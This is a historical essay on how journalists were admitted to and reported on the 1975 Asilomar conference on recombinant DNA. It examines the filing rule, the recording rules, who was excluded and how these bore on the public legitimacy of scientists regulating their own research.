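# Journalists at the 1975 Asilomar conference and the public legitimacy of scientific self-rule

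## Recombinant DNA and the press before the conference, 1971–1974

The Asilomar conference was a meeting of molecular biologists at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 140 scientists, most of them American, met to decide how to safely resume certain experiments that the field had agreed to postpone the previous summer. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms and usually copy inside a bacterium. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. People have since proposed Asilomar as a model for handling other new technologies, which is why *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), a university case study, examines it.

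The model is one of scientific self-rule: researchers set and apply the limits on their own research. American biologists already had a good deal of it by 1970. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, described a largely self-regulating profession that lived on public money, and thought the bargain depended on scientists staying credible with the public. (Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, from 1975 to 1981, so he was describing his own side of the bargain.)

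Credibility of this sort is close to what political theorists call legitimacy. Public legitimacy here means that people outside a group accept that the group may make a decision, even if the decision itself is wrong. Suppose the governors of a school move the start of the day to half past seven. Parents may think the hour absurd and still accept that governors set the hours. One can find out whether they do accept it by looking for protests or taking a poll. Whether they have good reason to accept it is a separate question, which depends on what the governors knew about the buses and whose objections they heard. Parents who never learned of the meeting won't protest, so their silence doesn't count in the governors' favour.

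If a reporter from the local paper sat at the back of the governors' meeting, parents could read the next morning who argued for what. This would be press access, which lets reporters watch a group make its decision, but the parents would still have no say. Public participation gives outsiders a voice or a vote. If two parents joined the governors and voted, that would be public participation, even if the reporter were shut out.

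### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

DNA is the long molecule that carries hereditary instructions, and a gene is a stretch of it. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two sources with enzymes, joins the pieces and puts the result into a living cell that will copy it. The piece that carries the foreign gene into the cell is often a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that sits apart from a bacterium's chromosome and copies itself. When the bacterium divides, both new cells inherit the foreign gene. One cell of *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, can have 100 billion descendants in a day, according to a documentary clip in Distillations' podcast history of the affair, *Science, Interrupted* (2025).

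In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus, as a possible vehicle for carrying genes into mammalian cells. Researchers had isolated SV40 in 1960 and soon found that cells infected with it gave hamsters tumours. They also found it in some lots of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells. Berg's laboratory planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* as well, which caused worry mainly because *E. coli* normally lives in the human intestine.

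The fear was roughly that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes would get out of a flask and into a laboratory worker's gut. It would survive there, or pass the new genes to hardier bacteria, since *E. coli* can exchange DNA with other species. It would then spread from person to person as gut bacteria do, and some of the people who carried it would develop cancer. Nobody had shown that any of this would happen, or run the experiments that would rule it out. The laboratory strain, K-12, colonised humans poorly, and no one had tied SV40 to a human cancer.

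Laboratory habits made matters worse. Many of the newcomers were biochemists who, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, thought of viruses more as chemical reagents than as germs. Fredrickson recalled researchers handling viruses on open benches and drawing cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection.

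The proposed remedy was containment, either physical or biological. Physical containment keeps the microbe from escaping through measures that range from ordinary careful practice to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Biological containment weakens the microbe so that it dies if it escapes. For some experiments, the 1976 NIH guidelines would require a strain of *E. coli* in which only about one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

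### From a telephone call to a letter in *Science*

Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the SV40 plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, was alarmed. On 28 June 1971 he telephoned Berg and told him, in effect, to use a virus that could not grow in a bacterium that lives in people. Mertz remembers Berg asking who "this kook" was. Berg consulted colleagues, decided he could not call the risk zero, and within months shelved the *E. coli* part of the work.

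All this happened in private. Fredrickson relays a report that Pollack, in his last lecture of the course, objected to people doing the messiest experiments in secret and announcing them afterwards at a press conference. A recent precedent for going to reporters earlier was not encouraging. In 1969 the Harvard researcher Jonathan Beckwith and his colleague James Shapiro had isolated a single bacterial gene, called a press conference and warned that the work would do more harm than good. According to Distillations, *The New York Times* belittled their arguments and other scientists were no kinder.

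Berg and Pollack then took the more usual step of holding a scientific meeting. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, met at Asilomar from 22 to 24 January 1973 to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. The organisers made no effort to invite the press, although they later published the proceedings as a book. Recombinant DNA hardly came up. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine profile of Berg, notes that the participants discussed biohazards and containment but not the ethical questions.

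Francis Black of Yale remarked that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments. The two men were arguing in front of other scientists about how much risk outsiders should bear. The exchange later appeared in a book that anyone could buy, which offered limited openness, but more than Berg and Pollack's telephone calls had.

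By then the technique was getting easier. Mertz and a colleague had found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two sources will cling together. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory in San Francisco had supplied the enzyme, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They combined two plasmids that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic and got the hybrid to multiply in *E. coli*.

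Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Gordon Conferences are private, so nobody may record the talks, and participants may not use what they hear without the speaker's permission. After Boyer spoke, someone in the audience remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA they liked. Two younger researchers, Edward Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. They got about half an hour on the last morning, after many participants had gone home.

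Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to set up a study committee. Singer and Söll then consulted all the participants by post. Support for writing to the Academy was strong, but Peterson reports only a slim majority for publishing the letter in the journal *Science*, so a few different votes might have kept the warning from being published.

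In their draft, Singer and Söll (1973) called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and mentioned no benefits. In the version that *Science* printed on 21 September 1973, they wrote that some hybrids might prove hazardous, and added that the experiments could advance knowledge and help with human disease.

Publication in *Science* made the matter available to any reporter, but few wrote about it. Victor McElheny, an experienced science journalist who would soon cover the subject for *The New York Times*, did not hear of recombinant DNA until the following April. *A DNA danger* (Dixon, 1973), a column in the British weekly *Spectator*, was an early exception. It explained to general readers what DNA does, how researchers could now join it across species and why a hybrid might cause cancer. Bernard Dixon was responding to a *New Scientist*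 article by Ziff, one of the two who had pressed for the discussion in New Hampshire. Dixon stressed that the risks were hypothetical, raised the possibility of germ warfare, and praised the scientists for speaking up. In this case, at least, the scientists seem to have gained some trust by warning the public.

### The moratorium and the newspapers

The Academy asked Berg to head its committee. At the time, researchers were telephoning him to request materials for what he called "horror" experiments, and when he asked about the dangers, he found they had given them no thought. On 17 April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments, and the group decided to do roughly that.

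McElheny knew about the meeting a week in advance. Scientists he had called about another story told him about the technique and the proposed moratorium in the same conversation. Without consulting his editors, he chose to write about the achievement first. His article ran on 20 May 1974 under the headline "Gene Transplants Seen Helping Farmers and Doctors", two months before readers of the *Times* learned of the technique's dangers.

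Philip Handler, the Academy's president, worried that the appeal would look like a private letter from some scientists to their colleagues. The group therefore became an official committee of the Academy's research council, and reviewers recast the draft, which had dwelt on the signers' own sacrifice, as a call to scientists everywhere. Four more researchers signed, including Boyer and Cohen, bringing the total to eleven. Fredrickson thought these changes helped reduce the suspicion that a handful of Americans had acted on impulse. The changes affected legitimacy in a narrow sense, the signers' standing with other scientists.

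The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One was building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that the concern was one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It does not use the word "moratorium", which Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, traces to the debates over atomic weapons.

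The committee released the letter at a press conference at the Academy in Washington on 18 July 1974, eight days before *Science* printed it, so reporters had the news before most biologists did. Three years earlier, such news had travelled by telephone between laboratories.

McElheny's second article appeared that day as "Genetic Tests Renounced Over Possible Hazards". David Perlman's article in the *San Francisco Chronicle* was titled "A Danger in Manmade Bacteria". Peterson quotes another headline of the time, in which scientists urged a "ban on Genetic Research". *Geneticists and Gene Transplants* (1974), a feature in the specialist weekly Science News, was subtitled "A Historic Call for a Ban on Research". "Ban" overstated the signers' request, since they had asked for a voluntary delay of some experiments and left most genetic research alone.

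Comment was friendlier than the headlines. *The Washington Post* clearly endorsed self-rule, holding that research was "surely not a matter for the police to control" and putting its hope in the collective conscience of scientists. The alarm also faded quickly, if Time's *Doomsday*, a later cover story, is right that newspapers paid the subject "scant attention" until Asilomar. Some interest survived the summer, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Should biologists curb research?* (1974) dates from October. Most likely, there was a brief burst of coverage in July, then occasional pieces.

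The National Library of Medicine says that all researchers observed the moratorium, though many had protested against it. A commercial supplier enclosed a notice with its enzymes forbidding their use in the deferred experiments. Public support was stronger in Britain than in the United States, according to Peterson. People in Britain had a recent reason for caution, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people.

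McElheny came to think the letter was a mistake. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Why Asilomar conference was a bad idea*, he said that it "invited thunderbolts from heaven". He said he had known that it would set off a firestorm of ill-informed "brave new world stuff" and that political and public interference would then dash realistic hopes. Some scientists shared this fear at the time, including Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, who worried that the debate would needlessly disturb the public and lead to harmful restrictions on all research.

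McElheny was recalling events long afterwards, and the *Post*'s comment doesn't fit his recollection well. The political fights came later, mostly from 1976. McElheny also gave the best reply to his own complaint when he told Distillations that anyone who wanted certain experiments delayed had to tell the research community in a way that would reach it, and "that meant a public letter". Berg could hardly have warned every laboratory that might order a plasmid while keeping the newspapers out of it. In 2015, in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, McElheny granted that a democracy requires public discussion of such questions and asked only that it be rational.

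Peterson divides the politically active scientists of the period into radicals, such as the group Science for the People, and reformists, and finds that both wanted the implications of genetic engineering discussed in public but disagreed over who should decide. The radicals wanted the general public to have much more say in which research went ahead and how, while the reformists wanted scientists to take the lead, arguing that only scientists had the expertise to weigh risks against benefits. Berg and his co-signers had in effect taken the reformist side by calling for a 1975 meeting of "involved scientists".

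## How reporters were admitted to Asilomar, and on what terms

Berg and his co-signers had called for a meeting of scientists and had not promised to admit anyone else. Planning began on 10 September 1974, when Berg's organising committee and several other biologists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Fredrickson, they had worked out nearly the whole programme by the end of the day. They had also decided to tape the sessions for an archive instead of publishing proceedings, because of the time and labour that publication would involve.

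This made any reporters in the room more important. The January 1973 meeting had produced a book, but this time outsiders would have to rely on the organisers' own summary or on what the reporters wrote.

It is unclear who first proposed admitting reporters or whether anyone objected. Fredrickson did not attend, and in the preface to a later memoir he dates his first visit to the conference centre to February 2000. He reconstructed the meeting from archives, interviews and the conference tapes. He writes that Berg asked colleagues for names and made the final choice of scientists, and that sixteen reporters also received invitations and accepted the filing rule. He does not say who chose the reporters or why there were sixteen. For the press arrangements, he refers readers to *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story* (1978) by John Lear, who was not one of the reporters there.

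Forty years later, Berg told Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that draws on interviews with the organisers, that they had deliberately included the media. GMWatch, a campaigning website critical of genetic engineering, gives a slightly different version, in which the conference "eventually" let some of the press in after critics objected to the lack of public participation. That would suggest that the organisers first kept reporters out and then admitted some under pressure. GMWatch offers no evidence for this, but Berg was not a neutral witness either, since he was recalling a decision that reflected well on him.

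The organisers' motive is better documented. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, who sat on the organising committee, recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *The media at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner* that "everybody was worried about a cover-up". He attributed this to Watergate, whose influence he thought few of the Europeans understood. The timing supports his explanation, as President Nixon had resigned in August 1974 and his successor pardoned him two days before the planning meeting. That autumn was a bad time for experts to announce that they would settle a question of public safety behind closed doors. Berg gave Grace much the same reason, saying that with reporters present, nobody could call the conference "a secretive meeting of scientists" that had handed down conclusions for everyone else to live with.

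The organisers may also have wanted to give their account before their critics gave theirs. In his oral history, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (2000), Berg said that if his group had not drawn attention to recombinant DNA, Science for the People would have done so and called it dangerous. He thought the radicals' message was "blunted" because the biologists raised the safety issue first. He was talking about the whole effort since 1974, not the press in particular, but this view would have given him a reason to want reporters at the meeting.

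But the organizers also wanted participants to talk freely. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues told the National Academy of Sciences in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance to secure "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". Neither they nor Fredrickson stated the reason for the filing rule, but it was probably the same one. Scientists would be arguing over whose experiments were dangerous in front of reporters who could put the argument on a front page.

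The frankness of the discussion is open to dispute. Grace reports Henry Bourne's claim, based on what Boyer and Stanley Cohen had told him, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to speak their minds or vote as they believed. If so, they were afraid of each other, and no rule about newspapers would have helped. But Cohen's own conduct does not fit this claim well. On the last morning, in front of the reporters, he protested loudly that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording, and then voted against it.

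### The filing rule

Reporters could attend the conference, but they could send nothing to their editors until it was over, a little after noon on Thursday 27 February. The conference had begun on Monday 24 February, so reporters for daily papers had to hold news for up to three days, while a magazine writer with a deadline weeks away lost nothing. On Tuesday, James Watson, who had signed the letter that started the moratorium, called for it to end, and Maxine Singer got up at once to ask him what had changed in the past six months. A daily paper would ordinarily have reported this on Wednesday.

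The rule gave the scientists time to change their minds out of public view. On Tuesday, the working group on animal viruses presented a two-page report in which all but one of its members proposed that most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines for cancer viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis of NIH dissented, arguing that work with animal virus DNA should also wait for safer carriers. A day later the group produced a new version that endorsed both physical and biological containment, and everyone signed it. If Wednesday's newspapers had reported the first version as the virologists' position, they might have found it harder to abandon. That counts in the rule's favour, although nobody can say whether it affected the outcome here.

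Science reporters were used to journal embargoes, under which a journal sends them a paper some days before publication and they agree to print nothing until a fixed hour. They can read the paper properly and telephone other scientists for criticism without rushing, because their competitors have to wait too. The filing rule at Asilomar had some of the same advantages. The sessions were highly technical (Fredrickson jokes that the reporters earned honorary degrees in molecular biology), and a reporter who had to file every evening would have understood less of them.

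A reader who hears of an embargoed paper a week late loses very little, because the paper is already finished, but the arrangement at Asilomar delayed news of a decision that the scientists were still making. The organising committee wrote its provisional statement during Wednesday night, and participants got copies on Thursday morning and voted on it before lunch. The press conference was held on Friday, the same day that the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

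A morning newspaper that printed its story as soon as the rule allowed would therefore have reached its readers on the day the interim rules took effect. Under the filing rule, outsiders could respond only to a decision that the scientists had already made. It seems very unlikely that three days of earlier articles would have changed the outcome, and few readers could have followed an argument about plasmids from a distance, but a member of Congress or a trade union official could at least have telephoned before the decision was made.

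Journals also restrict what scientists may say to reporters, and this has caused more resentment than the embargo. In a 1996 dispute reported by the American Physical Society, a speaker at a physics meeting turned down a press conference for fear that *Science* would drop his article, although he was free to present the work at the meeting itself. Phillip Schewe, who had offered him the press conference, called the editor's conduct "an act of extortion". The conditions at Asilomar were nearly the reverse. Reporters could hear everything said in the sessions, and none of the known terms stopped scientists from talking to them, but they could not print what they heard yet.

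### Microphones in the chapel

The rules on recording were worked out on the first day, in the chapel where the conference met. The organisers were taping the sessions, and any speaker could ask them to stop. Participants then noticed what Fredrickson calls a "small forest of microphones", which the reporters had set up. After a discussion, the reporters were allowed to use their recorders in preparing their stories, provided that no one broadcast any of the tape.

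Brenner, one of the organisers, recalled a vote on whether reporters should have to switch off their recorders when the official one stopped. He remembered being the only person who voted that they should. If his memory is right, the other scientists present were more relaxed about the press than he was.

As a result, the speakers' right to have the official tape stopped was of little use, and no one invoked it. The reporters' machines would have kept recording, and the request would have alerted every journalist in the room that something delicate was coming.

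Permission to record the sessions helped newspaper and magazine writers considerably, because they could check quotations and replay technical passages they had not understood, such as comparisons of *E. coli* strains. Broadcasters benefited less because they could report what had happened but could not air the scientists' arguments. The ban on broadcasting the recordings protected speakers from having half a minute of an angry exchange played on the evening news, but it also removed much of the reason for radio and television reporters to attend.

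Berg and colleagues told the Academy that participants had been assured the official recordings were for the archive only. They proposed that the Academy keep the seven reels and forbid anyone to copy or distribute them. They also did not publish everything the working groups had written. Richard Novick, who chaired the group on plasmids and bacterial viruses, pressed for his group's long report to appear in full. According to the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, the organisers refused because people might take it for a minority report.

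The organisers were thus fairly open with the reporters in the room but somewhat guarded about what was put in writing. Fredrickson's own history shows how much later readers came to depend on the reporters as a result. He could use the archived tapes, yet for the sharpest exchanges of the second day, including Watson's call and Singer's reply, he relied on a book by Michael Rogers, who had been there for *Rolling Stone*.

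### The sixteen reporters

Accounts differ on how many reporters came. Fredrickson lists sixteen by name, and Peterson also gives sixteen, out of 153 participants. Time counted eighteen. The organisers, who should have known the number, put it at 21 out of 155. Only Fredrickson gives names, so the other two or five reporters cannot be identified. Sixteen out of about 150 is roughly 11 per cent, while the organisers' figures give between 13 and 14 per cent.

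Sorted by type of outlet, the sixteen on Fredrickson's list were:

| Type of outlet | Reporters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American daily newspapers | Robert Cooke, *Boston Globe*; George Alexander, *Los Angeles Times*; Victor McElheny, *New York Times*; David Perlman, *San Francisco Chronicle*; Jerry Bishop, *Wall Street Journal*; Stuart Auerbach, *Washington Post*; Judy Randal, *Washington Star-News* | 7 |
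| Scientific and medical journals | Cristine Russell, *BioScience*; Gail McBride, *Journal of the American Medical Association*; Colin Norman, *Nature*; Nicholas Wade, *Science* | 4 |
| Popular science magazines | Graham Chedd, *New Scientist* and the television series *Nova*; Janet Weinberg, *Science News* | 2 |
| General magazine | Michael Rogers, *Rolling Stone* | 1 |
| Foreign daily newspaper | Rainer Flöhl, *Frankfurter Allgemeine* | 1 |
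| Broadcaster | Angela Fritz, Canadian Broadcasting Corporation | 1 |

The sixteen reporters were well suited to covering the conference. Several were professional science writers, and McElheny and Perlman had covered the moratorium letter in July 1974. A general reporter from a small paper might have struggled to follow the discussions, and would have been more likely to resort to stories about monsters and plagues. Four of the sixteen worked for outlets based outside the United States, counting the British *Nature* and *New Scientist*.

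Even so, it was a narrow group. Six of the sixteen wrote for science or medical journals and magazines, whose readers were already interested in such subjects. The seven American dailies all came from Boston, New York, Washington and the two big cities of California, although some sold their articles to papers elsewhere. The list includes neither the Associated Press nor United Press International, the large wire services that gave most American newspapers their national news. The only connection to an American television or radio network was Chedd's work with *Nova*. Fredrickson's list also shows no reporter from a newsweekly, including *Time*, which published a count of the reporters at the meeting.

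This matters for legitimacy because readers of the *Washington Post* or the *Boston Globe* had a good chance of learning what the scientists had done, while people who relied on network television depended on an editor who had no reporter there and could not have used the sound anyway. The organisers probably did not intend this, since looking for a small number of competent science writers would have produced roughly the same list. But choosing reporters who understand scientists also favours reporters who get on with them, and when the hosts decide who covers a meeting, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these was the reason for the choice.

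### Who had no seat

Everyone else had to be invited as an expert. Berg and colleagues said they invited people whom the chairs of the working groups had chosen for a session, people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and people with special knowledge of the hazards. They did not look for official representatives of any organisation. The rule followed from the 1974 letter, and it predictably meant that most of those who decided how much to restrict the research wanted to do it themselves.

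The participants included scientists from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle, because the organisers expected industrial production to create the greatest hazards. No one attended on behalf of the people who would work in those plants. Krimsky complained that the conference had drawn on too few fields, with little representation from the health sciences and none from environmental groups. He suggested that the organisers could have asked specialists in infectious disease for nominations, issued an open call for papers on the risks, or approached occupational health bodies. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view. Another participant, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, thought that all but a handful of those present had virtually no experience of handling dangerous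 microbes, and called them "innocents abroad".

The absence of laboratory workers is perhaps the most surprising, since Berg knew that they had views. In his oral history, he recalled that technicians and dishwashers at Stanford had become worried around 1970 about researchers working with SV40 near them. To calm them, Berg, who then chaired the department, put the work in an adjacent building with filtered air and negative pressure, which keeps air from leaking out. This was better containment than most virologists then used. Five years later, nobody invited any of these workers to the Asilomar conference, although an escaped microbe would probably have reached people like them first.

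Four lawyers did get in, and how they did so shows that the organisers could be flexible. One, Daniel Singer, was Maxine Singer's husband and organised Wednesday evening's legal panel. Another, Roger Dworkin of Indiana University, heard about the conference and wrote to Berg to ask whether he could speak. Grace reports that Dworkin's talk, on who would have to pay if recombinant DNA hurt someone, frightened the scientists into agreeing on restrictions the next day. So the one outsider known to have asked to take part had more effect than most of the experts, which gives some support to Krimsky's view that a wider invitation would have improved the discussion. Krimsky conceded, though, that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues, which he thought was the organisers' main concern.

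### The letter from Science for the People

The demand for public participation reached the conference in an open letter from the Genetic Engineering Group of Science for the People, which participants received on Wednesday morning. Its nine signers, among them Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT, all worked at universities in the Boston area. They wrote that "decisions at this crossroad of biological research must not be made without public participation". They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the field had adopted several proposals for widening public input.

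The signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists who could have followed every talk at the conference, so nobody could dismiss them as ignorant of the science. They were also asking for a say for others, not for themselves. On Monday David Baltimore had reminded the participants that if they could not reach consensus, they had no one else to turn to. The signers answered that they could turn to the public.

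Accounts differ on whether the organisers shut this group out. Krimsky and Lear agree that Berg invited Beckwith, who did not come. Peterson adds that Beckwith could not attend and suggested sending a postdoctoral researcher who also belonged to Science for the People. The organisers refused, saying they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of particular organisations. Berg and Baltimore believed they had invited King, but he said they had not. Fredrickson went through the archives and could not settle the question.

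The charge of deliberate exclusion looks weak in Beckwith's case, since a committee intent on keeping out radicals would not have invited the best known of them. The organisers' refusal to accept his substitute is harder to defend. It was consistent with their principle of not seeking official representatives from anyone, but when the only critic certain to have been invited could not come, they chose to leave his place empty rather than give it to a junior colleague who shared his views.

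The scientists did not formally discuss the letter, and scientific presentations filled the rest of the morning. Reporters were presumably free to pick up a copy and to write about it once the conference was over. That evening, the lawyers the scientists had invited gave them a similar message. Daniel Singer told them that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say in it, and Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania said that public and governmental bodies would insist on having one. According to Fredrickson, the scientists instead became more determined to close ranks and show that they could finish what they had begun.

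LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who later served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, treats the press terms as a minor matter. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he calls the meeting's "semi-private character" and narrow invitation list details one can quibble about. He is right if the decision belonged to the scientists, since the filing rule was then a courtesy that let them think aloud for four days, and the public lost nothing by waiting until Friday. But if the signers of the open letter were right that other people should have had a part in the decision, the delay was more serious, because it covered the only days when those people could have asked for one.

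## What the reporters wrote in 1975

When the scientists went to lunch on Thursday 27 February, the reporters could finally use what they had collected since Monday. They had watched molecular biologists make public policy, which few of the biologists had done before, and the process had been untidy. Readers told only that the scientists had agreed on safety rules would have had little basis for judging those rules. Knowing who had objected and how hurriedly the others had agreed would have helped.

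### Four days in the chapel

Monday's sessions were mostly about science. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, asked the speakers not to talk down to any laymen in the audience and to address one another as scientists. Matthew Cobb told Distillations that Baltimore also kept biological weapons and medical and commercial uses off the agenda. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, recalled that the chairs ignored questions from the floor about public policy or postponed them until Wednesday night. The only policy remark he heard often was that scientists must avoid outside control.

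The quarrelling began in earnest on Tuesday, when Richard Novick presented his group's report on plasmids and bacterial viruses. The report sorted experiments by danger and recommended precautions. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, was gravely worried about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson asked the panel members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little experience. Anderson also criticised their grammar. James Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions in Novick's report, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed.

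Fredrickson took this sequence from *Biohazard* (1977), Michael Rogers's book based on his reporting for *Rolling Stone*. Part of it can be checked against a recording David Perlman made for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which Distillations broadcast fifty years later. On the tape, Singer asks for a summary of "what has changed between last July and now", which roughly matches Rogers's version, where she asks about the last six months. Watson's answer is not on the tape. Victor McElheny summed up Watson's position as a warning that the scientists were asking for "cops in the lab" over risks that nobody could quantify.

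Rogers thought Sydney Brenner "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar". Shortly after Watson's outburst, Brenner asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work could be done with absolutely no hazard. After a pause, he told them they had not come to decide "what's to be done in America next week". That afternoon he led a session on biological containment, and the mood improved, probably because weakening a bacterium was a problem the scientists knew how to tackle. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up late and by morning had designed a safer carrier on paper. Stanley Cohen was less enthusiastic and said that talk of safer carriers had the tone of "let's wait for the Messiah".

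On Wednesday evening the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were making ethical judgements whenever they decided how much risk was acceptable, and that they were not competent to set the ratio of risk to benefit. Dworkin explained that an injured person could sue both a researcher and the university. Jurors would have a large part in deciding the case, he said, "precisely because they are experts in nothing". He also suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on laboratory rules. Rogers remembered the room going very quiet. Dworkin considered all this elementary law and was surprised that it frightened the scientists much as escaped microbes frighten other people.

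The fright was partly planned. Capron told Distillations that around dinnertime on Tuesday, Daniel and Maxine Singer took him aside and said the lawyers would need to shake things up. Part of this was in print by April 1977, when Time called the session a "calculated shock treatment".

On the last morning, participants received a 2,500-word statement at half past eight, began discussing it at nine and had to leave the conference centre by noon. They proposed amendments faster than Dworkin could write them down. People who asked for more time were told that the wording did not have to be perfect, because the statement was not a legal document. One man protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's report. Paul Berg called for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang, and observers counted four or five against.

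Fredrickson names five dissenters: Watson, Lederberg, Cohen, Philippe Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin. Anderson voted in favour. He explained in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. At least one man in the near-unanimous majority therefore thought the matter was still open, which reporters could not have learned from the show of hands. In Xconomy in 2015, McElheny recalled only Watson and Lederberg as warning voices.

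### The first stories

The statement allowed most experiments to resume, with precautions matched to the danger, but said the most dangerous ones would have to wait. Reporters could therefore write with equal accuracy that the scientists were going back to work or that they were restricting themselves. Dworkin wrote that the scientists had lifted the moratorium, while Time wrote that they had voted to continue the ban on "the worrisome experiments".

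McElheny covered the conference for *The New York Times*, which reported afterwards that the purpose had been "to balance the potential hazards and benefits of the new techniques for manipulating genes" (quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*). This description gave the benefits a little more weight than the organisers had. Baltimore had told the opening session that discussing hazards was more important than discussing benefits, and the organisers had asked speakers to play the benefits down. The newspaper's emphasis is consistent, though, with McElheny's choice in May 1974 to write about the achievement before the danger.

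One sentence is weak evidence of how a newspaper covered the conference. It fits a picture of responsible people weighing promise and danger together, but it does not show how the article opened, whom McElheny quoted or whether he mentioned the open letter from Science for the People.

The evidence from the specialist weeklies is a headline in Science News, for which Janet Weinberg attended the conference. The magazine's 8 March issue carried *Asilomar Decision* (1975), whose subtitle, "Unprecedented Guidelines for Gene-Transplant Research", presented the rules themselves as the news. The previous summer the magazine had announced a "Historic Call for a Ban", so its headlines had moved from prohibition to regulation, and the new title was unlikely to alarm readers.

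*The Washington Post* reported part of the dispute. On Sunday 9 March, ten days after the conference ended, it printed Lederberg's complaint that the group was being "railroaded", for which Dworkin cites the paper. Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had attended, was making a serious criticism of the procedure. But he was an insider who feared that the rules would become law, while the signers of the open letter wanted the moratorium to continue and other people to help decide when it should end. A reader who saw only Lederberg's objection might have thought that scientists were arguing just among themselves about how strict the restrictions should be.

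The signers' letter also gave reporters a quotable line, comparing the conference to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. Neither Fredrickson nor Distillations mentions a newspaper that printed the comparison that spring, though one may have. The line evidently drew less attention than the lawyers, who appeared in enough stories to be annoyed by them. Dworkin complained that the press "insisted on describing" all four as lawyers, a word that probably made newspaper readers think of litigators. Three were law professors, and the fourth was vice president of an institute for the study of bioethics.

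Nicholas Wade of *Science* had followed the subject for longer than most of the sixteen. In November 1973, five months before McElheny heard of recombinant DNA, he had published an article there on the hazards microbiologists faced. Fredrickson credits him with recording Robert Pollack's remark that tumour virus research was in a "pre-Hiroshima condition". For the conference itself, Fredrickson points readers to Wade's 1979 book, *The Ultimate Experiment*, and does not cite his news report, so it is unclear how Wade opened that report, which side of the quarrel he gave the most space, or whether he quoted the absent critics. This is a pity, because most biologists who had stayed at home would have looked to *Science* for news of the conference.

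### The Rolling Stone article

*The Pandora's Box Congress* (Rogers, 1975) was the last story to appear and is by far the best remembered. *Rolling Stone* published it in the issue of 19 June, sixteen weeks after the vote and thirteen days after *Science* printed the scientists' final statement. It filled nine pages, among advertisements for Grateful Dead T-shirts and a cassette repair service.

Rogers was 22, with degrees in physics and creative writing from Stanford, and would rather have written about rock music. He told Distillations that his editor, Jann Wenner, had made him the science writer on the grounds that anyone could interview Stevie Nicks, "but only you can explain recombinant DNA". At Asilomar he was the youngest reporter and felt less established than the others. His magazine's name helped him with the few scientists under about 35, who were happy to talk to him.

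Rogers's title suggested danger by alluding to Pandora, who in Greek myth opens a container and releases every kind of evil. But he seems to have been more interested in the people trying to contain the danger. He wrote about the scientists as characters, and he noticed that they were meeting in a chapel beside the ocean, where life began, to discuss how to manipulate life. He added that one rarely finds one's metaphors "so apt or so cheap".

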